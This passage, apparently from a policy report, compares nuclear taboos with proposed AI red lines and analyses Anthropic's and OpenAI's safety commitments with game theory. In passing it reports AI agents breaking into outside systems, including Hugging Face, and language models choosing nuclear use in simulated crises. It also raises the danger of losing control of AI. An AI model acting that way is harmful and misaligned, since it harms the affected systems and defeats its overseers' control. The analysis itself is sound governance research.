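Nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, whatever they thought of red lines. Transparency alone won't stop thresholds from eroding, but it could show how often they do. A record of this would have to include every threshold that companies and governments have published since 2023, even those no model has approached, since a list of famous failures would prove little. For each threshold, it would give the original wording, the promised response, the date a model first came close, and what happened next. It would also list every change to the threshold, whether the change made it stricter or looser, and the reason given.

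If thresholds generally erode, most changes should loosen them, and the changes should cluster in the months before a model would have crossed the old threshold. If companies are learning, some changes should loosen thresholds and others tighten them, and both kinds should follow new evidence about the danger. Outsiders can start with the companies' own records, such as Anthropic's published log of its revisions. But Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI's list of its 2025 changes is incomplete, so outsiders should also keep the old versions.

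The few cases so far are mixed. Anthropic put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, as promised, and found the burden reasonable. It doubts that it could meet the requirements of its higher levels alone, and has since withdrawn its pledge to pause. OpenAI loosened its rule on releases before it had a model at the Critical level, but slowed down when it thought it might have one. These cases roughly fit Schelling's account of salami tactics, in which a defender responds when the burden of responding is small compared with the loss it prevents. If that pattern continues, the highest thresholds are the least likely to hold, because their promised responses are the most burdensome.

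## Could restraint in AI become a taboo?

A limit can hold without a burdensome response if hardly anyone able to cross it seriously considers doing so. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. No country has used one in war since August 1945, although several have fought wars in which one might have helped. Scholars call this a tradition of non-use if governments expect each other to refrain, and a taboo if people also think using the weapon is morally wrong.

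### How nuclear weapons went unused

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) called the absence of nuclear war the most spectacular event of the previous half century. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow had warned that without drastic disarmament, nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty", and nobody seemed to think he was exaggerating.

The first temptation to use nuclear weapons again came in Korea. In the summer of 1950 the North Korean army pushed American and South Korean troops back to a small area around the port of Pusan, where they seemed unable to hold out or to leave. A landing at Inchon rescued them. Chinese armies then entered the war and inflicted another disaster, and the fighting lasted until 1953. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to beg President Truman not to use the bomb. But Schelling did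 not recall anyone in the American government worrying that using it would spoil a tradition of non-use, which hardly existed yet.

President Eisenhower's government tried to stop a taboo on nuclear weapons from forming. In February 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that it should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Eisenhower soon approved a policy paper under which nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions. In March 1955, when China was threatening the island of Quemoy, he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

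The United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Schelling thought Dulles might have welcomed a chance to fire it at an invasion fleet, far from any civilians, because this would have shown that nuclear weapons could be treated as ordinary weapons, but China did not invade. A year earlier, Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, partly to make such bombs internationally acceptable.

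The next two presidents reversed the policy. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, pressed NATO to build expensive conventional forces so that it would not have to rely on nuclear ones. In 1964 President Johnson said that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another", and that using nuclear weapons now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years of non-use, treating them as an investment that a single nuclear explosion would destroy.

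The United States later fought in Vietnam without nuclear weapons, as Britain did in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan rather than use them. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials insisted that any war in Europe would be nuclear. But they also spent heavily on making aircraft able to drop conventional bombs, an ability that would have been useless in such a war. Schelling counted this as arms control, even though the Soviets denied taking part.

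### Why small weapons counted

By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. It is hard to see why a small nuclear depth charge exploded far out at sea would be worse than an ordinary one, but Schelling reported two answers. Many people felt that everything nuclear was different, and that anyone who had to ask why would not understand. Others reasoned, as Schelling had about limits of degree, that with no natural stopping place, an army that used any nuclear weapon would probably end up using bigger ones.

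People who accepted the second argument opposed some weapons because they were mild. They objected to the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, because commanders would be tempted to use it. By the same reasoning, they opposed digging canals and harbours with peaceful nuclear explosions, because this might accustom the world to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s some engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously reject this proposal without feeling any need to explain why.

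But the line was not obvious at first. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, explains that most American leaders in 1945 saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of the bombing they were already doing. Several later decisions set it apart. In 1946 Truman gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a UN commission defined a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", that grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological weapons. Such decisions helped create the nuclear line, which is encouraging for people who want to establish one for AI.

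### Convention, taboo or prudence?

In Schelling's account, non-use became a convention that each government had reason to keep because the others had kept it so far. The longer the record of non-use, the stronger that reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 15 by using a nuclear weapon today and lose 100 if another country later used one against it. If breaking a long record raises the chance of that later attack from 10 to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises by 30, which is more than the gain, so the government should refrain. In 1950, with almost no record to break, using the bomb might have raised the chance only from 40 to 50 per cent. The expected loss would then rise by only 10, and the government would go ahead. A convention is therefore weakest when it is new, and non-use in the early years depended on luck or some other kind of restraint.

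Tannenwald thinks that much of the restraint on using nuclear weapons came from moral feeling. By a taboo she means a shared belief that using them first is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has done so. Truman halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. A worldwide protest movement, the UN and states without nuclear weapons built up the taboo while the American government resisted it. Some of this pressure was cynical. A communist-led organisation started the 1950 Stockholm petition to ban the bomb partly to discredit American weapons, but 500 million people signed it.

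Prudence alone could explain the non-use of nuclear weapons, without a convention or a moral objection. Leaders may have feared nuclear retaliation, doubted that the bomb would be much use on the battlefield, or worried about their reputation. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, objects that fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint towards countries that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam, Argentina or Iraq. All three attacked the forces of nuclear powers, which suggests that they did not expect a nuclear response. She doesn't claim that the taboo explains everything, and allows that luck played a part.

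Someone who attributes the restraint to prudence can answer that such a country may have a nuclear-armed patron, or that a leader may fear setting a precedent. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), a review of this research, includes both among the rationalist explanations. But fear of precedent is also Schelling's explanation, and a leader who fears a reputation for immorality is responding to other people's moral beliefs. This makes Eisenhower's restraint in Korea hard to interpret. Tannenwald attributes it to the taboo because Eisenhower worried about public reactions, but a president with no moral objections of his own might have worried about them too.

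The explanations have different implications for small, accurate nuclear weapons. If people object to nuclear weapons as such, greater accuracy should make no difference. If they object to killing civilians, or fear only the scale of the destruction, Goddard and Larkin point out that a precise, low-yield weapon could make nuclear use more acceptable.

### What the public would approve

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tried to measure the nuclear taboo by asking Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda, varying how much better a nuclear weapon would work than a conventional one. Support for the nuclear strike rose sharply when it had a military advantage. Opponents seemed mainly to worry that it might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That reasoning is closer to Schelling's convention than to a moral taboo.

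In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino tried to recreate Truman's choice. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a news story about a war that Iran had started. The president could send troops to Tehran, which would lead to about 20,000 American deaths, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Depending on the version, the bombing was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

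About 60 per cent said they would approve of killing the 2 million, and an even larger share would approve of the conventional attack, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Approval did not always mean preference. Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) reports that respondents preferred either of the smaller attacks to an invasion, but did not prefer the one that would kill 2 million. When another version offered a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power, 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon.

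These answers contrast with what people say about nuclear weapons in general. Approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85 per cent in 1945 to 46 per cent in 2015. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83 per cent said that a nuclear attack on a populated area should never be legal. Many people seem to oppose such attacks in principle until they have to weigh that principle against the lives of their own soldiers.

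The wording of a survey also affects its results. Goddard and Larkin report that Carpenter and Montgomery reran the al-Qaeda experiment with added questions about international law and found that ethical and legal norms did restrain respondents. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* summarises other experiments, in which vivid information about the effects of nuclear weapons lowered support for using them.

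The surveys are good evidence that most Americans do not find nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence against a taboo among leaders, who would have to deal with the consequences and may expect more outrage than the surveys measure. They are weaker still as evidence against Schelling's convention, which requires only that governments expect each other to refrain. But they mean that a president who wanted to break the convention in a desperate war could probably find public support.

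### The limit on bombing cities

An earlier limit did not survive the Second World War. When the war began in Europe in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians from the air, and Britain and Germany both agreed. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and within weeks Germany was attacking London every night. In March 1945 a single American raid on Tokyo killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people, about as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately.

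In the same war, both sides in Europe kept their gas off the battlefield. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why they bombed cities but withheld gas, since each side could retaliate for either. A better explanation is that governments could start bombing cities gradually and without an obvious change of policy, which was impossible with gas. Factories, ports and railways are in cities, and bombers often missed, so each government could stretch the meaning of "military target" a little further each month, and its enemy could not tell a change of policy from bad aim.

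### Four tests for an AI norm

The comparison suggests four questions about a proposed AI norm. Does it prohibit a discrete act? Is there a vivid precedent that makes people recoil from that act? Would others notice a breach? What benefit does a government or company give up now by complying?

| Act | Discrete? | Vivid precedent | Visible breach | Benefit given up now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a nuclear weapon | Yes | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes | Occasionally large |
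| Letting AI decide to launch one | On paper | Only near misses | Not before a launch | Small |
| Using lethal autonomous weapons | Rarely | None that is clear | Rarely | Large in wartime |
| Building superintelligence | No | None | Perhaps too late | Very large |

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is one sentence in a meeting summary, with no legal force and no inspections. Biden left office two months later, and its standing now depends on whether his successors and Xi choose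 to treat it as binding.

The norm is easy to keep. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan also said that neither country had been about to hand over control. This made the statement easy to agree on, but it also makes each year of compliance weaker evidence of restraint than a year of nuclear non-use was. Johnson could point to 19 years of peril because governments had been tempted to use nuclear weapons and had refrained, but they may not yet have faced the temptation to automate.

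The nearest thing to a precedent is a 1983 incident in which a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. It is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but far fewer people know about it than about Hiroshima. There is also a risk that an officer will approve whatever software recommends, which is more worrying because language models have often chosen to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises.

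Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014, but a limit on autonomy has the same weakness as the old limit on bombing cities. A person may fly a drone to within a few hundred metres of a tank and let software guide it from there if jamming cuts the radio link. The next version's software can take over a kilometre away. The wreckage looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2021 UN investigators reported that drones capable of attacking by themselves had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but it remained unclear whether they had done so autonomously.

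Restraint would also mean giving up a large benefit, because an army under heavy jamming may lose most of its drones if it insists on human control. A narrower rule against machines that choose people as targets would still allow missile defences and be easier to recognise. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines drew a similar line and helped to make a common weapon disreputable. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. Even if a stigma holds in peacetime, it may weaken among the countries that most need the weapon.

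A norm against building superintelligence does worst on every test. As with other limits on capability, it would be hard to specify which training runs are forbidden or to detect them from abroad. Complying would also mean giving up profits and military advantages every day, whereas governments have had reason to consider using nuclear weapons only in occasional crises.

The lack of a precedent may be the most serious weakness. People learned to dread nuclear war from the destruction of two cities, which the rest of the world survived. A disaster caused by a superintelligence might leave nobody able to form a taboo. A smaller accident could provide the precedent, but it would have to be vivid. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a pause at one company, but it left no photographs like those from Hiroshima. Campaigners for red lines may do better to stigmatise a particular act,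 such as letting AI systems train their own successors without human approval.

### A taboo on use or a ban on development

The nuclear taboo covers using nuclear weapons but not building them, though nuclear history is often cited as proof that humanity can hold back from a dangerous technology. Two states can race to build something that both regard as nearly unusable. Tannenwald notes that the world's arsenals grew to nearly 70,000 weapons in the 1980s, over the same decades that using them became steadily less acceptable.

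The record on developing nuclear weapons is weaker. The first nuclear powers built their weapons before they asked others to abstain, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five of them keep their arsenals pending disarmament. India and Pakistan still tested weapons in 1998. Sweden and Switzerland, which had once expected to acquire nuclear weapons, gave up the idea, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. But it is hard to tell how much a norm contributed to these decisions, or how much the treaty's promise of help with civilian nuclear technology did.

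Biological weapons offer a closer parallel, since a 1972 convention forbids countries even to develop them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Almost nobody defended such weapons in public, which shows that a moral norm existed, but the norm gave other countries no way to know what was happening in closed laboratories.

AI also blurs the distinction between having a technology and using it. A bomb in a bunker does nothing until somebody decides to detonate it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and a more capable system might do serious harm before its makers had decided to use it for anything. A taboo on use would still be valuable against dangers that depend on a human decision, such as using AI to disarm a rival. Restraint would have to begin during development to address the danger of losing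 control, and the nuclear precedent gives the least support for restraint at that stage.

### Early signs of a taboo

Tannenwald finds evidence of the nuclear taboo in what people say, in institutions and in behaviour. Praising a norm in public is easy, so complaints about it are better evidence. Dulles would not have tried so hard to remove the taboo in 1953 if he had not felt constrained by it. A norm of restraint in AI would already be having some effect if generals began to complain in private that they could not let software choose human targets, or if executives told investors that they were falling behind because no respectable company let AI train its successors unsupervised.

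Institutions would begin to treat the act as a category of its own, as Truman did when he took the bomb out of military custody, and they could do so well before it was illegal. A government might require its head of state to approve any fully automated AI research, even if a project looked safe. Tannenwald adds that the burden of proof rises with each new treaty or forum in which leaders would have to defend a decision to use nuclear weapons.

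The most convincing sign of a taboo would be spending money to avoid needing the forbidden thing. An army might do this by buying jam-resistant radio links so that people could keep controlling its drones, much as the Soviet air force bought conventional bombers so that it could fight without nuclear weapons. Another sign would be people refusing harmless exceptions, as arms controllers did when they rejected generating clean electricity from nuclear explosions. AI companies have so far tended to do the opposite, allowing an act once they have safeguards for it.

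A government's response to its own breach would also be informative. If it hid or denied the breach, it would be conceding that others had a right to object. If it called the breach routine, it would be trying to make the act seem ordinary, as Eisenhower did for nuclear weapons with his remark about bullets. A mature taboo might be hard to observe, because people might not even discuss breaking it. Schelling never heard anyone discuss whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan.

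## Can AI companies bind themselves?

Private companies build most frontier AI, so any red line or taboo has to restrain companies as well as governments. Schelling wrote mainly about states, which have armies and answer to no higher authority. A company has no army, but courts and governments can punish it, and its investors, customers and staff can leave. Some of Schelling's commitment devices are therefore stronger for companies than for states, and others are weaker.

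### How a company differs from a state

Of the ways to make a commitment credible, contracts gain the most when the parties are companies rather than governments. Suppose a company would make $3 billion by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready. If it had signed a contract to pay a charity $5 billion if it did so, it would wait, and rivals who read the contract would expect it to wait. Two governments cannot easily do this, because no court can make either of them pay. But a court can't take more than a company owns, so a penalty may not deter a company that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than everything it owns now.

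The law can also force a company to disclose information. In November 2026 Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice AI speeding up its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

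Staff are another source of pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Employees can also see whether the company keeps its word. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 of them, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. A government can classify such a report and prosecute anyone who leaks it. (Employees who own shares do have a reason to keep quiet.)

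Some of a company's firmest commitments push it to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, every month of a pause becomes more expensive. The commitments would then make it harder for Anthropic to slow down, much as burning a bridge kept Schelling's army from retreating.

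Giving the decision to someone else works less well, because a company can usually take it back. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. The board must consult the trust before changing the safety policy, but does not need its consent.

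A company's threats are weak too. It cannot sabotage a careless rival's data centre without committing a crime, and threatening to race harder adds to the danger. Making a deal with its rivals is also risky, because agreements between competitors to hold back products may break competition law, even when the reason is safety. But it can announce what it will do by itself, and on what conditions, and see how the others respond. This is tacit bargaining, and Anthropic's safety policy is the longest-running example.

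### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from any company, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model became capable enough to need stricter safeguards before they were ready, the company would have to pause.

The pledge had some of the effects Anthropic wanted. Anthropic credits it with making staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, which led to better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish such policies.

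The company also adjusted its obligations. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month its stricter safeguards took effect, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats those safeguards had to withstand. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, and much less from an employee stealing the model. Both changes are defensible, but both made the policy easier to comply with, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the company was learning from experience or relaxing its commitments.

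In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint does little good unless the others join in. If one company paused and the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

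Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest levels of its policy alone. As an example, it cited a RAND security standard designed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. RAND itself described meeting this standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its top levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the first category, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It publicly grades its progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's filters at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records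 that Anthropic finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Finishing early is a good sign for the roadmap, though a company can meet a goal like this without falling behind its rivals.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Appendix A of the new policy contains three commitments that Anthropic calls competitor-contingent, meaning that they depend on what its rivals do or how far behind they are.

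| Condition | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop, such a model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay its own highly capable models as needed until it can |
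| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

The promises to delay apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead, or when every relevant competitor is demonstrably careful. Neither condition holds in a close race where one competitor is careless or keeps its safety work secret, which is the race people worry about most. The second condition is hard to meet because it covers every relevant competitor. If there are five, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that they all do is only 59 per cent.

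Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. The three conditions have not changed. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and described the addition as a clarification.

But the meaning of "highly capable" has changed. In February it meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Now it means either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed or is expected to. The second alternative also requires that automation is probably the cause and that further acceleration is likely. In July Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been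 dramatically slower without AI. Each revision changes when the promises about competitors begin to apply.

The disclosure of 10 November was the first real test. Anthropic had decided that it met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Whether it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model depends on which future models it had in mind and when they will arrive, and it did not specify either in the filing. Even if it will develop one imminently, Anthropic would have trouble showing that OpenAI and Google are far behind. It would also have trouble showing that all its competitors have the danger under control, after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems. So Appendix A probably does not require Anthropic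 to delay anything, even though the company wrote it for this situation.

Outside auditors can help with some of this. The nonprofit evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's private data, whereas governments rarely give foreigners such close access to secret programmes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, just short of doubling.

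But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes an audit less useful for supporting a promise between rivals. The redactions are meant to keep the evidence from people at OpenAI and Google, who most need to check Anthropic's progress.

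### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics of the February change can argue that Anthropic's pledge was never a commitment, because Anthropic kept the option to rewrite the policy. They have a strong case by Schelling's definition. The pledge was like a bet that Schelling's house buyer could cancel by himself.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published the day the policy changed, partly concedes this. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also admits that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself to the mast.

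The new laws don't fully solve this problem. California's, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. Anthropic also uses a separate document to comply.

A revisable pledge can still have some force if breaking it would significantly harm the company. Suppose breaking its word would reduce a company's payoff by 4 points through lost trust. The company will introduce promised safeguards that reduce its payoff by 3, but it won't go through with a pause that reduces it by 10. If it withdraws the pledge to pause before any model has triggered it, it might lose only 2. It should then withdraw if it thinks it will probably have to break the pledge later. Anthropic did something close to this. It introduced the safeguards it could manage in 2025, and removed the pledge to pause before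 reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply.

GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about such limits is better than a commitment the company won't follow in practice. This is right, because a false pledge can mislead governments into thinking they don't need to act. But the argument supports admitting that the old pledge was weak more than it supports leaving it weak. Anthropic could also have tried to make the pledge harder to break, for example by signing a contract with a penalty.

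Another defence is that rigid rules work badly when nobody knows what the dangers will be. The 2023 policy would have required stricter safeguards for any model able to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, did not call for them. Since February it has asked instead for a strong argument that a model is safe, whatever safeguards are used. This lets the company use what it learns, but makes its promises harder for rivals to check. Anthropic itself warns that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment.

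The best argument for the change is that only a conditional promise gives rivals a reason to be careful. If OpenAI knew that Anthropic would pause no matter what, OpenAI could take the lead by continuing. Appendix A works like the pledges of Schelling's Red Cross donors, each of whom gives only if the other does, but its conditions are very hard to meet.

Anthropic has slowed down several times since it withdrew the pledge. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. At the end of November, Amodei announced that it was holding back new models until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic also announced a delay of six weeks or more. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as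 a delay to a model's release, while Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) describes it as a delay to the first stage of training the next model. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of that announcement, so investors do not seem to have punished the company, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

These pauses count against the idea that Anthropic withdrew the pledge so that it would never have to stop. But they are not commitments, because the company can end them whenever it likes. A rival can learn from them that Anthropic sometimes slows down, but not whether it will next time.

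The company's latest promise is more definite but very small. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the statistician Olle Häggström finds this so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate us from the most dangerous systems, in which case the waiting periods add up to 12 weeks. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Comparing the two periods gives a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. But the 14-day wait could also work like the first small payment to the Red Cross in Schelling's example, if OpenAI or Google then made a commitment of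 its own.

### When two companies' promises depend on each other

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a clause about competitors since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. (The clause may not survive OpenAI's latest rewrite of the framework.)

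OpenAI promises safeguards but may lower them if a rival is careless. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay, but must do so if all its competitors are careful. The difference matters most when neither company knows what the other is doing. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic is free to go ahead until it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Because AI companies keep so much secret, they are usually unsure what their rivals are doing, which makes OpenAI's clause the more cautious on this point.

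Together, such clauses can help keep both companies cautious. If both have strict safeguards and can show it, OpenAI has no excuse to loosen its own, and Anthropic has to keep up. Neither needs to trust the other's intentions, because each knows it would be released from its own promise if the other became careless. Competition law is also less of an obstacle, since the companies have made no agreement with each other.

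The same clauses can also let companies weaken their precautions together. Suppose a third company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, as long as they stay a little better than the newcomer's. Anthropic no longer has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so it doesn't have to delay either. Both companies would have kept their commitments while letting the least careful company set the standard for all three.

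Mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose two companies each keep strict safeguards only while they believe the other does, and each has a 2 per cent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has lowered its safeguards. A company that makes this mistake lowers its own, and the other sees this and follows. The chance that both are still strict after two years is only 38 per cent. If each company reacted only when two independent auditors both reported a lapse, and each auditor had the same 2 per cent error rate, the chance would be about 98 per cent. Auditors may therefore be more useful for preventing false alarms than for catching cheats, as long as companies let them report to rivals.

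It is easier for AI companies to weaken their safety commitments than to restore them. Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safety measure, but only if the measure costs it no more than it cost the competitor, and it need not delay anything in the meantime. OpenAI's clause covers only how it may lower its requirements. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's February change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have less reason to restore its pledge.

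### A company against a government

In the same week that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it refused to give way on two other limits. The US defence department, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which could also cost it business with other military contractors. Anthropic still refused, and the department carried out the threat, according to The Next Web.

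This was compellence by a government with far more power than its target, and it failed to change Anthropic's terms. The refusal was expensive, which makes it better evidence of a commitment than the wording of any policy. Anthropic also challenged the designation in an American court, which has authority over both the company and the defence department. A small state facing a large one does not have that defence.

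But one company's refusal does not stop another from accepting the terms. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department almost immediately. It said that its contract ruled out similar uses, though it had accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic had rejected. As long as another supplier is willing to sign, one company's refusal causes the government little more than the trouble of switching. If every leading developer had insisted on the same wording, the department would have had to accept it, do without their models or try to force them by law.

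Anthropic may have found this line easier to keep than its pledge to pause because the two had different purposes. The pledge was meant to reduce the total danger from AI, so pausing seemed pointless to the company if its rivals went ahead. Someone who refuses to help with mass surveillance because it is wrong still has that reason to refuse if a competitor will do it instead.

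## Can rivals slow down together?

In 2026 many people at the leading AI companies, including some chief executives, said they wanted the companies to slow down together, since one that slowed down alone would achieve much less. They were in a similar position to Schelling's two Red Cross donors, each willing to give only if the other did. Whether such conditional promises can work depends on what each company would do if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down.

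### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down and racing. The table gives illustrative values for one of them in two games. The other company's values are the same.

| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

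In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, the companies would rather slow down together than race each other, and neither wants to slow down alone. If a company knows its rival will slow down, it still does better by racing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in an assurance game it does better by slowing down too. Schelling's householder and burglar were in an assurance game, since each would have held his fire if he had been sure the other would too.

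Let *p* be the chance that the rival will slow down. In the assurance game, slowing down is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so a company should slow down if *p* is above one half. Suppose it puts *p* at 40 per cent, and an auditor then inspects the rival. The auditor catches four out of five companies that are secretly racing and never accuses one that has slowed down. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, *p* rises to 77 per cent, so the company should slow down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a perfect auditor would make no difference without a penalty for racing or a credible threat to race later.

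Even in an assurance game, talk is less useful than an audit. A company that intends to race still gains if its rival slows down (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to promise restraint anyway. The statements of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of intent unless they obliged somebody to do something.

### The summer's statements

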